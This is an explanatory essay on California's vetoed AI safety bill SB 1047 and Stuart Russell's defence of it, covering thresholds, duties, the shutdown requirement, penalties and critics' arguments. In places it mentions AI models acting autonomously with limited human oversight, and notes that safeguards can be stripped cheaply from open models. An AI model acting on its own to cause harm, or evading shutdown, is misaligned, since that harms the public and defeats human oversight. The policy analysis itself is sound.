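# Stuart Russell's defence of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

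## What would SB 1047 have required, and of whom?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents said it would destroy innovation and turn developers into criminals. Stuart Russell was among the scientists who defended the bill and said the claim about innovation was false.

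Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and he has warned for years that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He argued for the bill with three others in the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), dated 7 August and addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are AI researchers who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. The four shared the letter first with TIME.

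### Which models and which companies

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations on numbers) and more than $100 million of computing power, at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million. The developer estimated the cost itself, but the estimate had to be reasonable.

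Which condition matters more depends on the price of computing. The two coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price then halves, a run of 10^26 operations costs only $50 million, and a developer would have to exceed 2 × 10^26 operations before any of the duties applied. Cheaper hardware would have raised the effective threshold without an amendment. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have reset the figure for operations every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out, and these would have moved only with inflation. So no regulator could, on its own authority, have extended the law to a model that cost $20 million to train.

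The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change what it does. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties itself. The bill called copies and lesser modifications "covered model derivatives", and the original developer's duty of care would have extended to them.

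The clause on derivatives covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means that fine-tuning a copy for $50,000 would have made it neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The legislature probably did not intend this gap. The June version of the clause had no dollar figure, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing of 18 June. A court might well have closed the gap, since the act required judges to construe it liberally.

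The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company has its headquarters. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that run very large computing clusters, meaning those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to cut the customer off.

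### What the bill meant by critical harm

Almost every duty referred back to one term, "critical harm", and the California Legislature drew it narrowly. It covered four kinds of event:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
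- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if the model only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the harm came from a larger piece of software to which the model had made no material contribution. The bill did not set a number for "mass casualties", and the fourth item was somewhat open to interpretation, but biased hiring software, deepfakes and lost jobs were plainly outside the bill.

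### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the model's risks over its whole life. The protocol had to set out safeguards and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to address what other people might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, could ask for the full version. The developer also needed cybersecurity good enough for the risks, including theft by well-funded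 and expert attackers.

The standard for all this was reasonable care, the ordinary legal test of what a careful person or firm would do. (Earlier versions had asked for "reasonable assurance".) The final text named four things that bear on whether a developer had met it:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the company followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
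- how rigorously the company had investigated and managed the risks.

None of the four was conclusive. Because one of them was a comparison with competitors, the industry's own practices would have strongly influenced the legal standard.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. It had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The only outright prohibition among the developer's duties was on releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer initially judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and no agency had to approve a model beforehand.

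The bill would also have required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which critics called a "kill switch". That meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The protocol would have had to describe when the developer would do this, and the developer would have had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on the model.

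From 1 January 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, the first within 30 days of a model's release. The statement had to assess which critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and describe how the signer had verified compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

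The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not prevent or punish employees' reports to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The same protection applied if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered or the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal complaints channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it to complain.

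### Enforcement, the Board and CalCompute

The attorney general would have enforced the duties through civil suits. The main penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. The penalty would have applied only from 2026, and only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only failed to publish its protocol would not have paid it, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, which after a catastrophe would probably have been far larger than the penalty. Developers could not have used contracts to shift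 their liability to customers.

The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have held a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Each year the board would have approved or rejected the Government Operations Agency's drafts of the new thresholds, the binding rules for audits and the guidance on preventing critical harm, but it would have had no power to license models.

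The final text of SB 1047 called for a consortium of 14 members to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by the start of 2026. Even this depended on the legislature funding it in a budget. The plan was less definite than its advocates made it sound. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, said the bill would establish a cluster for startups, researchers and community groups.

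### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below are from the official bill history, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 and 20 June | Amendments in the Assembly |
| 3 July | Further Assembly amendments |
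| 7 August | The four professors send their letter; the Assembly Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost the state money |
| 15 August | The committee passes the bill with major amendments, 11–3; the new text appears on 19 August |
| 22 August | Last amendments, on the Assembly floor |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
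| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Other vote counts have been published. Wiener's office announced 49–15 for the Assembly on the day of the vote, and 29–9 for the Senate in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members by name, records 48 in favour and 16 against. In his veto message, included in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

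When Russell and the three other professors wrote on 7 August, they were defending the bill's 3 July text, which differed from the one Newsom later vetoed. According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the July version would have set up a Frontier Model Division, a new state office with power to charge fees, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The August amendments removed both provisions, softened the standard of care and narrowed the shutdown duty. They made the bill stricter on one point, by bringing the first annual audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

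At least three of the four continued to support the bill afterwards. Bengio published an article supporting it on the day of the Assembly vote. Lessig joined a group of academics who backed it in early September. Hinton signed a statement by current and former AI company employees on 9 September, as Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

### Supporters and opponents

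The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. After the veto, the sponsors said their supporters included more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU and the National Organization for Women. The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes their press release at length. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill, and the AI company Anthropic judged the amended version good on balance.

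OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Senate Bill 1047*, 2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the bill. NetChoice, the Bay Area Council and several other groups signed a coalition letter urging a veto, which the Chamber of Progress announced in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The best-known opponents among AI researchers were Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who, like Bengio and Hinton, has won the Turing Award. Several Democrats in Congress, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, and the August amendments did not change their minds. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, acknowledging the changes but saying that substantial problems remained.

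## How did Russell answer the claim that the bill would kill innovation?

Critics who said SB 1047 would kill innovation made several predictions. Some expected compliance costs to ruin startups. Others expected large developers to stop sharing their models with small ones, or companies and engineers to leave California. Russell answered mainly in the letter he signed with Bengio, Hinton and Lessig. The four were fairly convincing about direct costs but said little about the risk that small firms would lose access to other companies' models.

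### The critics' case

The most detailed version of this claim came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Its main economic argument was that large software companies already employ plenty of lawyers, while a startup would have to pay outside counsel to comply, so a law aimed at the biggest developers could end up shielding them from competition. The firm also objected to regulating development at all. American software companies had generally been free to research and publish, and were regulated only once they dealt with consumers, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed duties before a company had a product.

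Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter in June that more than 140 founders signed. They wrote that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (Geek News Central, *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Their companies worked in areas such as healthcare and finance (ITPro, *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*). Probably few of them planned to train a $100 million model, so they had more reason to worry about how the bill would affect the models they built on.

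The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August. Li (2024) predicted that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and small companies, which were already behind the tech giants. The bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model. Li expected this to make developers defensive, because no developer can foresee every use.

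Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, rejected the bill's whole design, arguing in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that the law should regulate applications rather than the technology. An electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. In an earlier newsletter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng argued that if manufacturers were liable anyway, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose their blenders and dialysis machines.

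Other opponents stressed the effect on California. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* noted that the state depends heavily on capital gains tax, so even a marginal shift of startups to other states could hurt its budget. *Open Letter*, which had 228 signatories and called for a veto, warned of a "chilling effect" on investment. Its first signatories were professors at Berkeley, Russell's own university. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the main amendments, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It wanted federal rules instead. Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz estimated what compliance would cost or how many companies would leave.

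### Russell's part in the defence

The four professors' letter is the main record of Russell's support in 2024, but no sentence in it can be credited to him alone. TIME printed separate comments from Bengio and Lessig with its report on the letter, but none from Russell. He does not appear to have published an op-ed on the bill under his own name. Axios named only Lessig from the academics' letter of early September, so it is unclear whether Russell also signed it.

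Russell stayed involved until the end. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed him as an expert whom journalists could interview. In their joint letter, Russell and the three other signatories had complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. He repeated the sandwich shop comparison in his statement for a later bill, SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener's office reproduced in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

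Bengio was more active in public. He replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August, and Wiener's office helped place the piece (Bengio 2024, in *Yoshua Bengio*). He repeated much of the joint letter and added some detail, but Russell did not sign the article, and the additions are Bengio's own.

### The $100 million threshold

Bengio and colleagues called the claim about innovation false and gave five reasons. The first was that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which only the largest startups can afford. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had told TIME in June that no existing system would qualify.

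Andreessen Horowitz had already argued that the threshold was "largely meaningless", because many AI startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. This is weak evidence, because the bill counted the computing power for a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending nearly that much on one training run. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger. The text at the time set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models but no dollar threshold, so the professors' statement that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million was not quite accurate. The August amendments added the $10 million floor.

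Three imaginary firms show how the final text would have worked. Suppose that all three pay the same price for computing.

| Firm | What it does | Operations | Duties as a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains a model for $3 million | 4 × 10^24 | None |
| B | Fine-tunes a covered model for $4 million | about 5 × 10^24 | None |
| C | Trains a model for $150 million | 2 × 10^26 | All of them |

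Firm A would have used 4 percent of the operations needed for a covered model. Firm B would have needed more than five times as much computing to reach the fine-tuning threshold, so it would have stayed below that threshold even without the dollar floor. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would have remained responsible for B's version, although the wording on cheap fine-tuning left the gap described above. Firm C would have had all of a developer's duties, with a maximum penalty of $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

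Suppose that complying with those duties cost firm C $3 million a year for lawyers, auditors and extra testing, a figure chosen only for illustration. That is 2 percent of its spending on computing for this one model. The cost would have to be many times higher to determine whether the model was worth training, though delays or the fear of a lawsuit could matter more than these expenses. If firm C were a young company with no revenue, Andreessen Horowitz's point about lawyers would be somewhat persuasive.

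The coalition whose letter R Street published pointed out that if the price of computing fell by more than a third, a competitor could make firm C's model for under $100 million and have no duties under the bill, while firm C would still have them. This makes little sense for safety, since the two models would be equally dangerous. It is less serious as an objection about innovation, because companies that followed firm C would have had lower costs and fewer duties.

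Li worried that universities would cross the threshold if governments funded academic AI properly. To do so, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on one model. The bill defined the "persons" it regulated as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a public university would probably have been exempt, but a private one such as Stanford would not. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Goldman (2024) that charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and that their work helps outsiders understand the technology.

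These arguments leave open what would have happened to firms A and B if both had built their products on firm C's model. Firm C's duty of care would have extended to their modified versions, and it could not have passed its liability on to them by contract. To reduce its risk, it could have withheld downloadable weights from small firms, set tighter limits on their fine-tuning, or refused access to those it knew little about. The ban on shifting liability would have protected small firms from large ones, but it would also have given large firms more reason to be cautious about them. Andreessen Horowitz added that startups could lose a model overnight if the attorney general had it shut down.

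The professors did not discuss this effect in their letter. The worry is plausible, but companies that sell access to models earn money from their customers and can monitor use on their own servers. The pressure would therefore have been strongest on developers who release their weights, since they give up that control.

### Existing commitments

The professors also argued that large developers had already promised to take many of the safety measures in the bill. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI confirmed that it and other leading laboratories had made commitments to the White House on safety and evaluations in July 2023. Bengio pointed to further promises at the AI summit in Seoul. If the companies were keeping these promises, a legal duty should have added only modest costs.

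"Many" matters here, because a promise to the White House did not expose a company to a lawsuit by California's attorney general. There is also some tension in the letter, because the four relied on the commitments to show that the bill would be cheap to comply with, then wrote that the public could not rely on them because companies had such strong incentives to break them. Both can be true, but then the bill would have been cheap only for companies that kept their commitments. Bengio accepted this and regarded it as an advantage, because a legal duty would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

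A better objection is that the practices were too immature to put into law. According to Goldman, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June 2024 that the industry should first agree on how to scale up models responsibly. Andreessen Horowitz complained that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. The bill partly avoided this problem by letting developers choose their methods, but that made it harder for them to know in advance whether they had done enough.

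### Europe and China

The professors also argued that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, but they cited no particular provisions. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups replied in their letter urging a veto that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. They didn't say which mandates.

Both statements are correct. The European law is much broader. It covers AI in hiring, for example, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once training exceeds 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and has no minimum cost attached. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* wrongly suggests that the European Act does not consider size. The Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with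 $10 billion in sales, that is $300 million, compared with $15 million for firm C's first violation under the California bill, although California's courts could have added damages.

On a few points, however, SB 1047 would have required more than the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require developers to build in a full shutdown, according to Communications of the ACM. European developers give their safety plans to a government agency privately, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, whereas SB 1047 would have made them publish a redacted copy. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also include no direct counterpart to SB 1047's yearly outside audit.

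Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a government security assessment before launch, and SB 1047 contained no such requirement. The Chinese rules mostly concern political content, though, so they are not very similar to a bill about catastrophes.

The comparison with Europe does little to answer the critics. NetChoice and its allies thought regulation had caused Europe's technology sector to stagnate, so a promise that the bill would be milder than Europe's rules was unlikely to reassure them. A founder choosing where to start a company in 2024 would have been comparing California with Texas, which had no such law.

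### Would companies have left California?

The professors also argued that developers would gain nothing by leaving California, because the bill applied to every developer doing business there, wherever it had its headquarters. They thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety testing.

Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed the legal premise. It pointed out that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California or have any other connection with the state. Since courts presume that state laws apply only within the state, the firm concluded that developers could escape the bill by moving. It also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it violated the US Constitution. The authorities it cited included the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in California's favour over the state's pork rules.

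The professors were interpreting the bill, since its definition of a developer did not say this explicitly, but they were probably right about the practical result. The bill restricted the release of models as well as their training, and a company that offers a model to Californians is acting in California even if it trained the model in Texas. Moving its headquarters would not have changed that. The duties that applied before training would have been easier to challenge.

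The professors' argument is weaker against the possibility that a company could have kept selling in California but withheld its newest model, or opened its next laboratory elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta were holding back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. These examples show that large companies sometimes withhold products from a rich market, but they are less informative about a safety law such as SB 1047, since Apple's complaint concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Andreessen Horowitz also listed companies, such as Tesla and HP, that had already moved their headquarters or built major sites outside California, but those decisions predated the bill and had other causes.

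### Public confidence and "science fiction"

The last of the five reasons was that basic safety checks would strengthen public confidence, which AI companies need to succeed. This is the least supported of the five, because the professors offered no evidence that people would use AI more if SB 1047 passed. Polls did show support for the bill (Communications of the ACM cites an AI Policy Institute figure of 65 percent of Californians), but people can support a law without buying more of a product because of it. Li also wanted policy that builds consumer confidence, but doubted that this bill would do so.

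Some investors also called the bill unnecessary, saying it rested on "science fiction scenarios". The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but wrote that the risks were probable and serious enough to justify testing, and that some might emerge within years. They added that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if they were fictional.

That last argument works for liability but not for the rest of the bill. A company that is certain its model cannot cause a catastrophe loses little by accepting liability for one, but it would still have had to pay for the protocol, the tests and the audits. On the risks, the four mostly appealed to their own expertise, and other eminent researchers disagreed with them. NetChoice and its allies called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.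 They also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently. That research doesn't help their case much, since two of the bill's main categories of harm could involve a person who deliberately uses a model to build a weapon or attack infrastructure. The lack of past disasters isn't very reassuring either, because the models are new and quickly becoming more capable.

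The professors did not explicitly address Ng's distinction between technology and applications, but their comparison with aircraft and medicines suggests a reply. Regulators sometimes examine general components, as when the US aviation authority certifies jet engines separately from the aircraft they power. And when a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack, there is no product for a regulator to inspect, so the developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm in advance. Ng was right that no developer can guarantee safety, but the final text of the bill required only reasonable care.

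### Boeing and Airbus

Russell made his own argument about regulation and competitiveness in Paris in late July 2024, about two weeks before the joint letter. He was discussing a coming AI summit in France with Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In the transcript, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), he complained that industry was steering the summit away from safety and towards investment, and that governments had begun to treat AI as a vehicle for economic nationalism. He did not mention SB 1047 in making this argument.

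Russell thought it was a mistake to believe that avoiding regulation would give a country an advantage, and he gave the Boeing 737 Max as an example. He said Boeing persuaded the American government to relax its rules so that the company could introduce the aircraft without the usual long certification. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the whole fleet. In his view, the move towards self-regulation had almost destroyed one of the United States' most important export industries. He said he would much rather be the chief executive of Airbus, which had kept its focus on safety and used formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as intended. He expected AI agents to make damaging and embarrassing failures far more likely.

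The professors' letter gives the same example in one sentence. The example shows that weak oversight can cost a company far more than strict oversight would have, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats safety rules purely as a cost. It might apply to AI, where one catastrophe could bring public anger and much harsher laws for the whole industry.

Boeing is still only one case, and Russell chose it because it ended badly. Boeing and Airbus differ in many ways besides their regulation. Aviation authorities could also draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering standards, which had no equivalent for AI in 2024. The critics were mostly worried about new companies, and Boeing is an established one. Two companies dominate the market for large passenger jets, and expensive certification is probably one reason so few others enter it, so Y Combinator's founders could have cited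 the same industry as a warning about regulation.

The 737 Max example, if it is a good guide to AI, also supports a considerably stricter law than SB 1047. Russell's complaint about Boeing was that the government let the company check its own work. Yet the four professors recommended SB 1047 partly because it "relies on company self-assessments of risk" and required no government approval. Under the text they were defending, outside audits would not have begun until 2028.

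## Would the bill have sent developers to prison or ended open-source AI?

In the four professors' letter, Bengio and colleagues did not answer either charge directly or mention perjury or open-source AI. They wrote that SB 1047 had no licensing regime, did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training or releasing a model, and did not hold them strictly liable (liable however careful they had been) for a catastrophe. The direct rebuttals came from Senator Wiener, Lessig writing alone, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, so Russell cannot be credited with them.

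The four's actual statement was accurate, although an earlier version of the bill had come closer to licensing. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill so that, from 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. By August, the bill required developers only to hire an auditor.

### The perjury clause

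The claim about prison came from a clause on certifying compliance. In the version the professors were defending, a senior officer had to sign the company's annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury is a felony in California, with a sentence of two to four years.

Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a narrower claim in *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could mean jail for perjury. That is much closer to what the bill's perjury clause meant, provided the misrepresentation was deliberate.

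A person commits perjury in California by willfully stating as true something they know is false. Failing to foresee a misuse does not meet that definition, and only the officer who signed the certificate could have committed the crime, not the engineers who built the model. Wiener was right about Y Combinator's version of the claim when he told both firms in July that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither a harm caused by a model nor a wrong prediction about its performance would count.

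Andreessen Horowitz answered on 2 August with a better argument. The officer would have had to swear to judgements that nobody can state precisely, such as which critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. The firm feared that an officer who left out a dire but improbable outcome might be prosecuted, so lawyers would advise listing every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

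Section 125 of California's Penal Code gives this worry some support, because it treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified without qualification that a model was safe might have faced a perjury charge. But the bill asked for an assessment of the risks, which could have included the officer's uncertainty, so an honest and careful officer would probably have had little to fear.

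Brookings reported that some people also worried that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. This worry is harder to dismiss, because elected district attorneys bring most criminal cases in California, and after a disaster one of them might have searched a company's emails for an engineer's warning that the company ignored when it signed the certificate. Perjury convictions are rare because intent is difficult to prove, but an investigation can be costly and frightening even if it ends without charges. Still, it is reasonable to prosecute an executive who lied to the state about a model capable of mass casualties.

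The August amendments removed the perjury clause, eight days after the professors' letter. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certificate became a "statement of compliance" and the bill created no new criminal liability. Lying in the statement could still have led to civil liability under existing law on false documents. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference, since prosecutors seldom bring perjury cases. Still, anyone who repeated the claim about prison after August was describing a clause that was no longer in the bill.

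### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

Opponents also said developers would have to prove their models safe. The coalition whose letter R Street published wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Caltech researchers called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings.

The charge had more basis in the spring than later. An early version of the bill exempted a developer from most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. That test was demanding, but a developer that failed it could still train the model, as long as it followed the safety rules and no unreasonable risk remained.

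On 5 June the California Legislature replaced this wording with "reasonable assurance", and added that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". After that, the word "guarantee" was wrong. The exemption still had a serious flaw, because developers had to decide whether a model qualified before they trained it, and so before they could test it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 that would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. That was exaggerated, because nobody had to claim the exemption. But the Assembly committee agreed that the exemption put developers in an impossible position, and abolished it later in June.

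In August the bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". A developer would now have to show that it had acted carefully, rather than that the evidence gave enough confidence that its model was safe. A company that ran the best tests available and got inconclusive results would probably have taken reasonable care over its testing, but it would struggle to claim reasonable assurance. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more predictable in court, since judges have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries.

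The final text kept one rule about results, which banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had no explicit exception for a developer who tested carefully and missed the danger. Read very literally, the rule looks a little like the strict liability the professors said was absent. A court would more likely have asked what risk a reasonable person would have accepted, which is how the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains "unreasonable risk".

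### The "kill switch"

Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. If SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut down those copies, releasing the weights of a covered model would have been illegal in practice. Fei-Fei Li argued in August that the bill's shutdown requirement would have this effect. Whether she was right depends on the version of the bill.

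| Version (2024) | What the developer had to be able to stop, besides training | Copies downloaded by others |
|---|---|---|
| May | The model, its copies and derivatives on computers under the control of "a person" | Unclear, since the text did not say which person |
| 5 June | The same, on computers held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator | Exempt under some standard licences |
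| 20 June | "A covered model", and the derivatives that the developer controlled | Probably exempt, but the wording was ambiguous |
| August | Models and derivatives that the developer controlled | Exempt |

The exemption of 5 June covered models that people obtained under a licence granted to everyone on the same terms, without negotiation. Most open-weight releases work roughly like this. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the wording was needlessly hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced the definition with a shorter one. The committee then assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because developers would only need to shut down models they controlled.

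The committee's own text did not quite say that. It limited the duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", but put no such limit on "a covered model". A reader could reasonably take "a covered model" to include one that its developer had already released publicly. Li published her article while the bill had this wording.

The committee's reading was probably the better one. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy fell under the limited part of the definition, and the limit would have achieved very little if every copy were also "a covered model". But a company deciding whether to publish a model worth $100 million would not want to depend on that inference. Brookings called this case "more ambiguous" than the other misrepresentations it listed, which seems to treat Li fairly. It also said that earlier versions of the bill had clearly required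 the developer to have control, which is too generous to the bill, given the May wording.

The California Legislature's final text also added "controlled by a developer" to "a covered model", so developers would not have needed to be able to shut down other people's copies. The closest remaining requirement was that cloud companies be able to cut off customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. This would not have affected a startup running a downloaded model on a few rented machines.

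The August amendments also helped people who build on open models. Calvin pointed out that an open model may have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release. The amendments made clear that only a company's own fine-tuning would count towards the threshold at which it became a developer.

### Would releasing the weights have been reasonable?

A harder problem remained after the shutdown clause was fixed, because a developer's duty of care extended to modified versions of its model. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had acted unreasonably by publishing a dangerous model with no restrictions.

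The bill's duties never mentioned open-weight models, but above some level of capability the bill would have worked against them. Two companies might have equally capable models, both of which could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If the first company sells access through its own servers, it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, so it might well satisfy the bill. If the second publishes its weights, its safeguards last only until somebody removes them. It would have to show that its model was acceptably safe without safeguards, which it couldn't do because the model could give real help with a biological weapon.

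The second company would have had some defences. Calvin wrote that the developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The exception for information available elsewhere would have helped less, because other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a company could not have used it by saying that a rival had already released something equally dangerous. The drafting gap for cheap fine-tuning would probably not have helped, because the original model would still have enabled the harm.

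The bill would have restricted open release very little for models well short of that danger, which in 2024 probably included every model. The Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm, and the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them.

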